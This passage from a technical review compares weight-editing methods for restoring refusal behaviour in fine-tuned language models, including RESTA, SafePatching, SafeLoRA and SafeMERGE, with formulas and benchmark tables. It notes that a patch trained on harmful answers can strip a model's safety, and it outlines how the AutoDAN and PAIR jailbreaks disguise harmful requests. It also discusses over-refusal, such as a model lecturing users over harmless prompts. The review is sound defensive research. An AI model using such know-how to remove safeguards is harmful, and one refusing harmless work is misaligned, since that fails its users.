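On the English CatQA, RESTA undid about 65% of the damage in the LoRA models and 87% in the fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA model trained on code was the most damaged, and after the repair it still gave unsafe answers to 21% of the questions, down from 46%. The same coefficient was nearly enough for some models but far too small for this one, as expected if κ varies between models.

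RESTA did about as well on the other three English sets, which are a fairer test because the 100 questions used to build the vectors came from CatQA. According to the published paper's abstract, RESTA lowered the average over these three sets from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA, with drop and rescale included, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. The second pair is slightly too low because the paper's full fine-tuning averages for AdversarialQA and DangerousQA don't match the five results they summarise. The recomputed averages in the table above give an overall change from 10.9% to 2.0%. With either pair, the vector works on questions it wasn't built from. The test questions ask for harmful content directly, so the figures don't show how the repaired models would handle jailbreaks.

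The results look much worse in Vietnamese and Chinese, where a quarter or more of the answers stayed unsafe. This is partly because Llama-2-7B-Chat was already less safe in these languages before any fine-tuning. In the LoRA models, the vector undid 60% of the damage in Vietnamese, close to the 63% for the same two models in English, but only 44% in Chinese. A vector built from English questions therefore also works in other languages, but unevenly. The Chinese result after full fine-tuning is doubtful because both underlying figures match the Vietnamese figures for the LoRA models to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

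Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried drop and rescale with a drop rate of 0.3. They applied it to the change from fine-tuning, and added the safety vector afterwards:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta+\mathrm{DARE}(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}-\theta)+\gamma v$$

Zeroing some of the fine-tuning changes was meant to reduce their interference with the safety vector, but it helped only slightly. On CatQA, it lowered the share of unsafe responses after the repair from 13.22% to 12.17% for the LoRA models and from 4.68% to 4.34% for the others. Without the safety vector, drop and rescale barely improved the average results. This fits the mathematics, because rescaling preserves the expected fine-tuning change, including the loss of safety.

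### What the repair cost

Each model took one test of the skill it had been trained for, scored as a percentage. XCOPA and COPA test whether a model can identify which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third, and XNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Training data | Test | Undamaged model | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | Full | Full + RESTA |
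|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | XCOPA | 61.40 | 65.00 | 64.20 | 65.80 | 65.80 |
| Hindi | XNLI | 35.62 | 41.49 | 40.64 | 43.17 | 42.97 |
| English | COPA | 87.00 | 90.00 | 89.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| Code | HumanEval | 11.59 | 15.85 | 14.63 | 18.29 | 17.68 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 22.74 | 26.38 | 26.38 | 31.39 | 31.84 |
| Average | | 43.67 | 47.74 | 46.97 | 49.73 | 49.66 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report a performance loss of 2.41% for the LoRA models and 0.47% for the fully fine-tuned ones. These figures are averages of relative losses, so a fall from 15.85 to 14.63 counts as 7.7%. The average score fell by about 0.8 percentage points for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning.

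LoRA training had raised the average by only 4.1 points, so adding the safety vector removed about a fifth of that gain. After full fine-tuning, it removed about 1% of the gain.

The largest losses were in code, where the LoRA model dropped 1.2 points on HumanEval and the fully fine-tuned model dropped 0.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these losses amount to two problems and one problem, and chance could easily explain them. Still, LoRA training had gained the model only seven problems, so losing two of them would matter to a developer who had fine-tuned it for code.

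Bhardwaj and colleagues tested each model's abilities only in its own speciality, so they would have missed a loss of general knowledge or conversational ability. They also didn't measure over-refusal, which a reversed vector is likely to increase.

### The coefficient curve

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for the model trained on Chinese Alpaca and plotted its safety on CatQA and its task performance. As γ rose to 1, safety rose to about the level of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, while task performance changed little. A coefficient larger than the standard 0.5 would therefore have made this model safer with little further loss of task performance.

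One curve is too little evidence for using γ = 1 everywhere. The ten models had lost very different amounts of safety, with unsafe shares on CatQA between 8% and 46%, and the curve doesn't measure over-refusal. The researchers say they lacked the resources to test many settings for each model. They also didn't test larger models or transfer a vector from one language model to another.

### Merging with the original aligned model

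An even simpler repair needs no harmful data and no safety vector. The developer merges the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. In the simplest version, this is a weighted average:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}=\theta+\alpha t-\alpha\kappa v$$

With α = 0.5, the merged model keeps half of the damage and half of the task change. RESTA tries to remove only the damage, whereas averaging shrinks every change from fine-tuning. But averaging doesn't require the developer to create an unsafe model, and it can't overshoot as long as α stays between 0 and 1. At worst, a merged model in that range should usually lose part of its new skill.

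Averaging only makes sense if behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. If the scores of Bhardwaj and colleagues' fully fine-tuned mathematics model did change in proportion, the halfway model would solve 27.1% of the GSM8K problems and give unsafe answers to 7.5% of the CatQA questions. RESTA did better on both, with 31.8% and 1.8%.

Real models often do better than a straight-line trade-off, as the averaged CLIP models of Ilharco and colleagues did. A similar result is possible with refusals if, on the path from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one, the model gains most of the new skill early and most of the damage occurs late. The best α depends on how skill and damage change along that path, so a developer has to test several values on both safety and the task.

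Developers can also use other merging rules, such as spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. Choosing the arc or the line hardly matters for models this close together. Even if fine-tuning changes the weights by 15% of their overall size, the weight vectors at the two midpoints differ in length by only about 0.3%.

### Adding a change to the activations

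*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines a weight change with a second step that acts while the model is running. The first step subtracts a harm vector, which is the weight change that harmful training produces. Subtracting a harm vector is the same as adding a reversal vector, so this step closely resembles RESTA, but it keeps only the largest 10% of the vector's entries and multiplies them by 2 to 3.

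This edit changes far fewer weights than RESTA but isn't smaller overall. The largest 10% of the vector's entries must hold at least 10% of its squared length, so after multiplication by 2, the edit is at least 0.63 times as long as the full vector, compared with 0.5 times for RESTA. When Hazra and colleagues changed a larger share of the parameters, the model's MMLU score fell.

The second step, activation steering, adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations as it processes text, at a strength of 0.12, to push it towards safe answers. This does not change the weights, but the operator has to run the extra step whenever the model is in use. RESTA, by contrast, produces an ordinary model file.

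In *Safety Arithmetic*, applying both steps to WizardMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, cut the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, from 79.62% to 37.69%. Hazra and colleagues also applied the method to aligned models and to models with edited facts.

Utility scores fell slightly, from 46.9% to 45.6% on MMLU, from 82% to 81% on GSM8K and from 29% to 27% on HumanEval. The drop in code was again the largest, at about 7% of the original score, and again amounted to only a few problems. Unlike Bhardwaj and colleagues, Hazra and colleagues also tested for over-refusal with XSTest, and found that their method reduced it.

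### RESTA on newer models

In tests on newer models, RESTA's results ranged from a full repair of safety with almost no loss of general ability to no repair. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) got the best result by adding a RESTA vector to eight public models that others had derived from Llama-3.2-1B. The average safety score rose 5.8 points, from 50.9 to 56.7, slightly more than the 4.9 points the models had lost relative to the aligned original. Acceptance of harmless prompts improved by 1.6 points, and general ability fell by 0.5.

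RESTA did much worse on a medical assistant. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. With a coefficient of 0.3, refusals on HarmBench rose only from 57.5% to 60.0%, compared with 87.0% before fine-tuning. Refusals on AdvBench fell from 81.5% to 76.5%, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 50.6% to 46.5%. A different safety vector, made by further alignment training instead of reversal, did better on all three tests at a coefficient of 0.2. At full strength, that vector cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. It seems to have broken the model rather than made it too cautious, since an overly cautious model would have refused more.

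Some of the variation may come from the harmful data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) rebuilt RESTA from AdvBench and HarmfulQA because the original dataset was unavailable. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trained its unsafe copy on 5,000 examples from BeaverTails instead of 100 from CatQA.

Li and colleagues gave RESTA a harder test by using models fine-tuned on openly harmful examples. At γ = 1, it raised the safety rate of a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained on 100 such examples from 18% to 99%. Models trained on 500 and 1,000 examples from other harmful datasets stayed at about the same safety rates as before, ending at 15% and 8%. RESTA also failed on all three versions of Qwen3.5-9B. Task scores hardly changed at this strength, as in the curve of Bhardwaj and colleagues.

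Larger coefficients made the repair stronger but badly damaged the models' other abilities. Li and colleagues increased the coefficient, γ, until the safety rate of the model trained on 500 harmful examples reached 74.4%. At that setting, the score of a harmless model fine-tuned to summarise dialogues fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. A company that offers fine-tuning to many customers therefore couldn't apply a coefficient this large to every customer's model.

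## Choosing which parameters to patch

RESTA adds its vector to every weight, so a larger coefficient strengthens both its wanted and unwanted effects. A developer could instead add only the parts of a patch that matter for safety. *Towards Comprehensive and Efficient Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes SafePatching, a method for hardening aligned models that does this with two opposed patches. One increases refusals of harmful requests, and the other reduces refusals of harmless ones.

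The team later revised the paper under a slightly shorter title and changed some of the conclusions. The revision tested safety with four jailbreak methods, whereas the first version used plain harmful questions and one jailbreak method.

### Two patches from the same harmful data

The safety patch comes from gradient ascent on harmful answers. The over-refusal patch comes from ordinary training on the same answers, which removes a model's refusals, including the mistaken ones. Each patch is the difference between a trained copy and the backbone θ:

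$$P_S=\theta_{\mathrm{GA}}-\theta,\qquad P_O=\theta_{\mathrm{GD}}-\theta$$

This means the developer doesn't have to collect harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which are scarce. But anyone who has the over-refusal patch could use it as is to remove a model's safety, so the developer has to keep it secret.

The two patches work against each other. After one small training step, with learning rates η_S and η_O, they are exact opposites up to their size. Adding them with coefficients α and β gives

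$$\alpha P_S+\beta P_O=(\alpha\eta_S-\beta\eta_O)\,\nabla\ell$$

which is just a weaker version of whichever patch is larger. The sum can improve both safety and over-refusal only because training continues for many steps and the patches stop being mirror images.

In the first version, Zhao and colleagues trained both patches on 1,385 harmful examples from 14 categories of BeaverTails. They trained one with gradient ascent, using one pass at a learning rate of 0.000005. They trained the over-refusal patch in the ordinary way, using three passes at ten times that rate, so it is probably much larger.

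### Random retention

The next step drops some entries from both patches and rescales the rest. Zhao and colleagues set p, the share of entries kept, to 0.3.

With independent draws, both patches change a given weight in 9% of cases, only one does in 42%, and neither does in 49%. Most of the surviving changes are therefore to weights that the other patch doesn't change. But the conflict remains on average, because the expected sum is still αP_S + βP_O. Where the two patches cancel completely, their thinned versions also cancel on average, with some added noise.

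### Scoring the parameters

To favour the entries that matter most, Zhao and colleagues give each one an importance score, averaged over the harmful dataset:

$$S_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_h}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

L(x) is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer under the copy that produced the patch. The score comes from SNIP, a method for pruning networks, and estimates how much the loss would change if the entry were zero. A first-order approximation gives

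$$L(W_{ij}=0)-L(W_{ij})\approx -W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

An entry of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while an entry of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.2 scores only 0.002. Taking the absolute value before averaging stops an entry's opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling out.

Zhao and colleagues define W as an entry of the patch in the main text, but as a weight of the backbone in the appendix. A large pretrained weight could get a high score under the appendix's definition even if the patch barely changed it.

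They then take the top a% of entries in the safety patch and the top b% in the over-refusal patch, and remove the overlap:

$$I_S=\mathrm{Top}_a(P_S)\setminus \mathrm{Top}_b(P_O),\qquad I_O=\mathrm{Top}_b(P_O)\setminus \mathrm{Top}_a(P_S)$$

The paper's formula gives only the first of these sets, but its plots show one for each patch. Every entry in a patch's set survives. Random entries then fill up the patch until it reaches the overall share p. With P̃ for a thinned patch, the final model is

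$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha\tilde P_S+\beta\tilde P_O}{p}$$

### A small example

Suppose the two patches for a 2×3 weight matrix are

$$P_S=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2&0.1\\-0.3&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_O=\begin{pmatrix}-0.3&0.1&0.2\\0.1&-0.4&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying each entry by its gradient gives the scores

$$S_S=\begin{pmatrix}0.20&0.02&0.02\\0.12&0.06&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_O=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&0.02&0.02\\0.03&0.16&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

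Suppose the two highest-ranked entries in each patch count as important. The top-left entry is important in both patches, so either patch may lose it. The safety patch will definitely keep its bottom-left entry, and the over-refusal patch will definitely keep its bottom-middle one.

With p = 0.5, each patch keeps three entries, so two more come from a random draw. Suppose the draw leaves

$$\tilde P_S=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2&0\\-0.3&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde P_O=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.2\\0&-0.4&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

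The contested top-left entry has come back into the safety patch by chance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the change to the weights is

$$\frac{\tilde P_S+0.5\,\tilde P_O}{0.5}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.4&0.2\\-0.6&-0.4&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the full patches with the same coefficients would give

$$P_S+0.5\,P_O=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.15&0.2\\-0.25&0&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

In the full sum, the two patches cancel completely in the bottom-middle entry, which is important to the over-refusal patch. The selection restores that patch's change to the entry.

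SafePatching amplifies the selected entries as well as protecting them. It divides entries by p to make up for those that might have been dropped, but it never drops the selected ones. At p = 0.3, each selected entry therefore enters the model at 3.3 times its trained size, while the other entries keep roughly their trained size on average.

Zhao and colleagues select only a small part of each patch this way. They set a to 3% and b to 2%, so at least nine-tenths of the entries kept in each patch are chosen at random. The two patches still change the same weight in about 8 or 9% of cases, only slightly less often than if all the entries were chosen at random.

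### Results on Llama-2

The table shows each score before and after SafePatching. All scores except MT-Bench are percentages. Utility is the average of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat, revised version | Llama-2-7B-Chat, first version | Llama-2-13B-Chat, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, four jailbreaks | 24.00 → 7.25 | | |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | | 31.73 → 3.27 | 23.08 → 4.32 |
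| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | | 19.64 → 7.87 | 12.34 → 11.02 |
| Refusals, XSTest | 8.00 → 3.33 | 8.00 → 5.60 | 8.40 → 6.80 |
| Refusals, OKTest | | 4.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 1.00 |
| Utility | 40.35 → 40.42 | 40.35 → 39.99 | 45.78 → 44.84 |
| MT-Bench | 6.01 → 6.14 | 6.01 → 6.16 | 6.47 → 6.63 |

In the revised version, the attack success rate fell by more than two-thirds and no other score in the table got worse. SafePatching also beat gradient ascent with a KL term on attack success, XSTest refusals and MT-Bench.

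The XSTest result is uncertain because another table in the revised paper gives 7.60% instead of 3.33%. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and 7.60% is exactly 19 of them. No whole number of those prompts gives 3.33%, although 10 of OKTest's 300 prompts would, and so could an average over several runs. If 7.60% is correct, the patched model refused one prompt fewer than the original model. The over-refusal patch would then have done little more than offset the extra caution from the safety patch, though that would still be useful.

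The first version's problem is that its untreated model looks far too unsafe. It gave harmful answers to 31.73% of prompts, but Bhardwaj and colleagues measured only 1.51% when they gave the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, 200 prompts from the same source as AdvBench. The two teams used different judges, one GPT-4 and the other a small trained classifier. That can't explain the whole gap, because one of Zhao and colleagues' sample answers shows the untreated model plainly complying with a harmful request. Perhaps they prompted the model without its usual chat format. Whatever the cause, part of the fall to 3.27% may come from restoring safety the model normally has.

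The patched model may score higher on MT-Bench because the original sometimes lectures the user before answering, even though the benchmark's prompts are all harmless. When asked to list the names in a news story about a car factory, the original first objected that "Gigafactory" was a trademark and that the chief executives might not be men. GPT-4 gave that answer 8 out of 10. It gave the patched model 10 for listing the names without objecting.

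The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat benefited less. Harmful answers on BeaverTails fell by only 1.3 points, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 36.5% to 32.6%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in average utility. The 7B model lost only 0.3 points on GSM8K but 1.3 on MMLU.

Zhao and colleagues also compared SafePatching with three methods that change how a model chooses its next word at run time. All three cut harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to almost zero, but the model refused between 23% and 81% of the XSTest prompts. Two of them more than doubled the time per token. SafePatching adds no running time because it produces an ordinary model file.

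### Three more models and repeated patching

In the revised version, Zhao and colleagues also test Llama-3, Gemma and Mistral models, and report that SafePatching again struck the best overall balance. The comparison with other methods on Llama-3 is unreliable because the rows for gradient ascent and NPO, and most of the row for RESTA, repeat the Llama-2 figures, which looks like a copying error.

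Zhao and colleagues had to reduce the coefficient α to 0.01 for Gemma, whereas the first version used 1 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The safety patch from gradient ascent may have been far too strong for Gemma, which would be consistent with training on a loss that has no lower bound. Developers therefore can't reuse a coefficient across model families, even with the same recipe.

Developers may also need to patch a model more than once, because they discover new kinds of harm after release. Zhao and colleagues tested SafePatching on the same three rounds of training in which NPO had made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse nearly every harmless XSTest prompt. The rounds covered drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation about ethics, law and safety, and none reused examples from an earlier round. The table shows averages over the three rounds.

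| Method | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Refusals, XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24.76% | 8.00% | 6.01 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 3.10% | 27.07% | 2.65 |
| The same, plus training on random harmless replies | 3.78% | 18.53% | 3.95 |
| SafePatching | 8.38% | 4.33% | 5.99 |

SafePatching left more than twice as many harmful answers as gradient ascent, but otherwise kept the model intact. Gradient ascent ruined the model for conversation. Three rounds are too few to show whether small losses would build up over dozens of patches.

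### What each part contributes

The first version tested the parts of SafePatching separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared the full method with four standard merging rules. These rules also used random retention, so they differ from SafePatching in how they combine the two patches.

| Model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest | Utility | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 31.73 | 19.64 | 8.00 | 40.35 | 6.01 |
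| Safety patch alone | 0.00 | 0.08 | 98.40 | 39.27 | 5.31 |
| Over-refusal patch alone | 87.69 | 65.45 | 0.00 | 37.21 | 5.97 |
| SafePatching without random retention | 3.50 | 5.00 | 11.60 | 39.06 | 5.64 |
| Only entries important to both patches | 32.50 | 19.88 | 6.00 | 40.42 | 5.98 |
| Averaging | 48.27 | 26.01 | 0.40 | 40.17 | 6.19 |
| Task arithmetic | 44.42 | 21.21 | 2.00 | 40.46 | 6.19 |
| Fisher merging | 88.65 | 62.72 | 0.00 | 38.49 | 6.05 |
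| TIES | 18.27 | 16.98 | 2.40 | 40.23 | 6.04 |
| SafePatching | 3.27 | 7.87 | 5.60 | 39.99 | 6.16 |

Neither patch is useful alone, because the safety patch made the model refuse almost everything and the over-refusal patch made it comply with almost everything. In the revised version, each patch alone lowered utility by about one point, and the over-refusal patch raised the attack success rate to 81%. Combining the patches undoes most of this damage, so the second patch is worth including.

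Zhao and colleagues call random retention essential for preserving utility. In the first version, leaving it out lowered average utility by 0.9 points and MT-Bench by half a point, and doubled refusals on XSTest. In the revised version, average utility without it was 40.41, almost the same as with it, and only MT-Bench fell. Random retention seems to protect conversational ability more reliably than knowledge or mathematics.

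The evidence for the selection step is weaker. When Zhao and colleagues added only the selected entries, with no random ones, average utility was highest, but neither safety nor over-refusal improved much. The few per cent of entries with the highest scores therefore don't produce the patches' effect by themselves, and much of it depends on the randomly kept entries. It is unclear how the entries were scaled in this test, because the formula divides by p, which was zero.

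Patching only the entries important to both patches also left the model almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues see this as proof that the patches conflict in those entries. Opposite changes to the same weights would cancel, but the overlap contains at most 2% of the entries, and patching only the important entries outside it had little effect too. Patching too few weights would explain both results.

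### Do the standard merging rules make the model less safe?

Zhao and colleagues write that rival merging rules raise utility but make the model much less safe. In the first version of the paper, only task arithmetic fit that description, raising average utility but producing more harmful answers than the untreated model. Averaging and Fisher merging also produced more harmful answers but didn't raise average utility, while TIES made the model safer.

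Fisher merging did worst. Its scores nearly match those of the over-refusal patch alone, so its sensitivity weights seem to have made that patch dominate the other.

In the revised version, the claim holds only for Fisher merging. Task arithmetic reduced the attack success rate to 7.50% with a utility of 40.34, compared with 7.25% and 40.42 for SafePatching. The safety difference is one percentage point on one of the four jailbreaks, which could easily be due to chance. Adding two randomly thinned patches therefore gave almost all the safety and utility of SafePatching.

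In these tests, the main benefit of selection over plain addition is less over-refusal, and the evidence for that depends partly on the doubtful XSTest figure. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with plain addition and spend the effort on tuning α and β. Plain addition did poorly in the first version, which is a reason to test the balance carefully. If the over-refusal patch is too strong, the model ends up less safe than before.

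### RESTA on an undamaged model

RESTA with drop and rescale, one of the baselines in the revised version, made the undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat both less safe and more cautious. The attack success rate rose to 39.75%, and the reported refusal rates were 66.33% on XSTest and 41.60% on OKTest. These two refusal rates may be swapped, since 66.33% equals 199 of OKTest's 300 prompts and 41.60% equals 104 of XSTest's 250. Even if they are, over-refusal on XSTest rose fivefold.

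A reversed vector adds caution of every kind. An undamaged model has lost no caution for the vector to restore, so over-refusal is expected. This does not explain why attacks also succeed more often.

All of it came from two of the four jailbreaks, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN uses a genetic search to produce fluent cover stories, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies. Both can hide a harmful request in innocent-looking text. A vector built from harmful questions may strengthen the model's response to alarming wording without helping it recognize a harmful request that is disguised.

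An experiment in the first version fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers and subtracted the resulting change, essentially the RESTA vector, from the undamaged model. Harmful answers to direct questions fell from 31.73% to 1.54% on AdvBench and from 19.64% to 5.39% on BeaverTails, while refusals on XSTest rose to 68%.

But this doesn't explain why disguised attacks succeeded more often than before. One possible cause is general damage to the model, since adding the vector also lowered average utility from 40.35 to 36.57 and MT-Bench from 6.01 to 4.73 in the same experiment. A damaged model may be worse at recognising a harmful request inside a long story, and attacks that search for weaknesses may find more of them.

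Drop and rescale could have added to the damage. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply it only to the change from fine-tuning. An undamaged model has no such change, so the method should have no effect here. But if Zhao and colleagues applied it to the safety vector instead, they added random errors to that vector.

On Mistral, RESTA lowered the average attack success rate. Mistral's refusals were probably weaker before the patch, which would leave more room to strengthen them before the vector overshoots. Adding a reversed vector therefore does not always harm an aligned model, but anyone adding one should first test it on both jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

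### Where the important parameters lie

Zhao and colleagues plotted the selected entries for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The safety patch's entries were spread fairly evenly over the model's depth, with most in the middle layers, and were mainly in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The over-refusal patch's entries were mostly in the lower layers and more often in the attention blocks, which pass information between tokens. This fits an existing explanation of over-refusal, that the model's attention gives too much weight to an alarming word such as "kill" and too little to the rest of the sentence.

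The plots are weaker evidence than they seem. They show only the entries left after the overlap was removed, which makes the two patches look more separate than they are. About two-thirds of the weights in Llama-2-7B's attention and feed-forward blocks are in the feed-forward blocks, so a random selection would also be mostly there. It is more informative that the over-refusal patch is concentrated in attention, which has only about a third of those weights.

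High scores also don't prove that a region controls refusals, and adding only the highest-scoring entries had little effect on the model's safety. A stronger test would patch only the middle feed-forward blocks and compare the result with that of an equally large patch elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters and looked only at general safety, not at specialised fields such as medicine or law. They also made each pair of patches from the model that received it, so their results don't show whether a pair would work on a related model. A developer would have to train two patches for each new model and set five numbers: p, a, b, α and β.

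## Merging only some layers or directions

SafePatching selects entries within a patch. Related methods are designed to correct a fine-tuned model only where its fine-tuning conflicts with safety, to preserve the rest of the new skill. Seth and colleagues rank such repairs by how much of the model they change, from all the weights down to single neurons. A narrower repair puts less of the new skill at risk, but it has to change the right part of the model. It also assumes that safety occupies a distinct part of the weights, which researchers dispute.

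### Projecting the fine-tuning change

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, repair LoRA-tuned models without any safety data. Their method, SafeLoRA, takes the adapter and two reference models: the aligned model and the base model that it came from. For each weight matrix with an adapter, it first computes the change that alignment made:

$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected this difference as a safety vector because it also contains the helpfulness training. SafeLoRA never adds V to the model and only uses it as a filter. The assumption is that the directions in which alignment moved the weights are safe, and that fine-tuning does its damage by moving them in other directions. The filter is a projection, which keeps the part of the adapter's change ΔW that lies in V's directions and removes the rest:

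$$P=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}P\,\Delta W&\text{if }\cos(\Delta W,P\,\Delta W)<\tau\\ \Delta W&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the change lies entirely in V's directions, and it approaches 0 as more of the change lies outside them. SafeLoRA projects only the matrices that score below the threshold τ, because projecting all of them would remove too much of the new skill.

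An example with two weights shows where that cost comes from. Suppose alignment changed the weights by (2, 1), which gives

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the new task needed a change of (1, 2), and that fine-tuning did damage of (−0.4, 0.8) along the way. The adapter contains only the sum of the two:

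$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.4\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\2.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\,\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The projection removed (−1, 2). This included all of the damage, because the damage was at right angles to V, but damage made up only 40% of what was removed. The other 60%, (−0.6, 1.2), was task learning. The task needed the second weight to rise by 2, and it now rises by only 0.8. The cosine similarity here is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger the projection, while a threshold of 0.35 would not, leaving both the skill and the damage in place.

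The filter also misses changes that directly reverse the alignment. If fine-tuning had undone half of the alignment, the change would be (−1, −0.5). This lies on the same line as V, so the projection leaves it unchanged and it gets a perfect similarity score of 1. Reversing the sign of a change never alters its score. This matters because a movement straight back along the safety vector is the kind of damage that RESTA is meant to repair.

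### What SafeLoRA does to real models

The exact formula should not work on the Llama-2-7B matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted, because they are square. If a square V has an inverse, P is the identity matrix and changes nothing. If V has no inverse, neither does VᵀV, and the formula is undefined. The exact version still repaired their model, so the computation probably ignored V's weakest directions or was affected by rounding errors.

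Their main experiments use a faster substitute, which takes 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2:

$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here ‖V‖_F is the overall size of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C also rescales the part of the change it keeps, so it isn't a true projection. In the two-weight example, it multiplies the projected change by the length of V, about 2.24. If alignment had changed the weights by (0.02, 0.01) instead, the direction would be the same but the factor would be 0.022, so almost the whole change would disappear.

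For a square matrix, the average factor over all directions equals the typical size of V's entries. If alignment changes are under 0.002, like most of the fine-tuning changes Yu and colleagues measured, SafeLoRA erases nearly all the fine-tuning in every matrix it projects.

One of the experiments fits this reading. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every adapted matrix. The attack success rate fell from 95.76% to 3.03%, the same as the original model's, and the MT-Bench score returned to 6.34, close to the original 6.31. One would expect these results from deleting the adapter. Because the training data was all harmful, fine-tuning had added no useful skill that the projection could remove.

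In a more realistic test, the model was fine-tuned on the same 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries. At a threshold of 0.35, SafeLoRA projected only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summary score (word overlap with a reference summary) fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. Before fine-tuning, the model's summary score was 34%. The damage to safety therefore seemed to depend heavily on a few matrices.

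Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projections in about 35% of its matrices. The attack success rate fell from 20.61% to 10.30%, and the summary score fell from 49.37% to 49.04%. Applying SafeLoRA to a Llama-3 model trained only on harmless summaries lowered the summary score by 1.4 points and barely changed safety. All of these attack success rates count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as harmful.

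### Blending flagged layers with a safe adapter

SafeMERGE keeps SafeLoRA's similarity test but doesn't project the matrices that fail it. Instead, it merges each of them with the corresponding matrix of a second adapter, which the developer has trained to refuse:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

*SafeMERGE* uses SafeLoRA's score, so a change opposed to the safety direction passes as easily as one aligned with it. The paper nevertheless describes the failing layers as orthogonal or opposed to that direction.

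The safe adapter comes from ordinary refusal training on public data. The researchers trained adapters on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers, and kept the safest version. The adapter doesn't depend on the task, so a developer can train it once and reuse it for every fine-tuned version of the same aligned model.

A "layer" in these tests means one adapted weight matrix. The Llama models have 64 of these and the Qwen models have 56. At the best thresholds, between 0.65 and 0.75, SafeMERGE merged 28 layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 29 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, nearly half of the total, and 34 in each of the two Qwen models, about 60%. Merging as few as eight layers also made a large difference. In the merged layers, the task adapter's weight, α, was 0.7 or 0.8.

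The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, followed by the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. Both are percentages.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
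| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

RESTA erased most of what the Qwen models had learned. SafeLoRA preserved what the models had learned but did a poor job of restoring the Qwen models' safety. SafeMERGE made every model much safer and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

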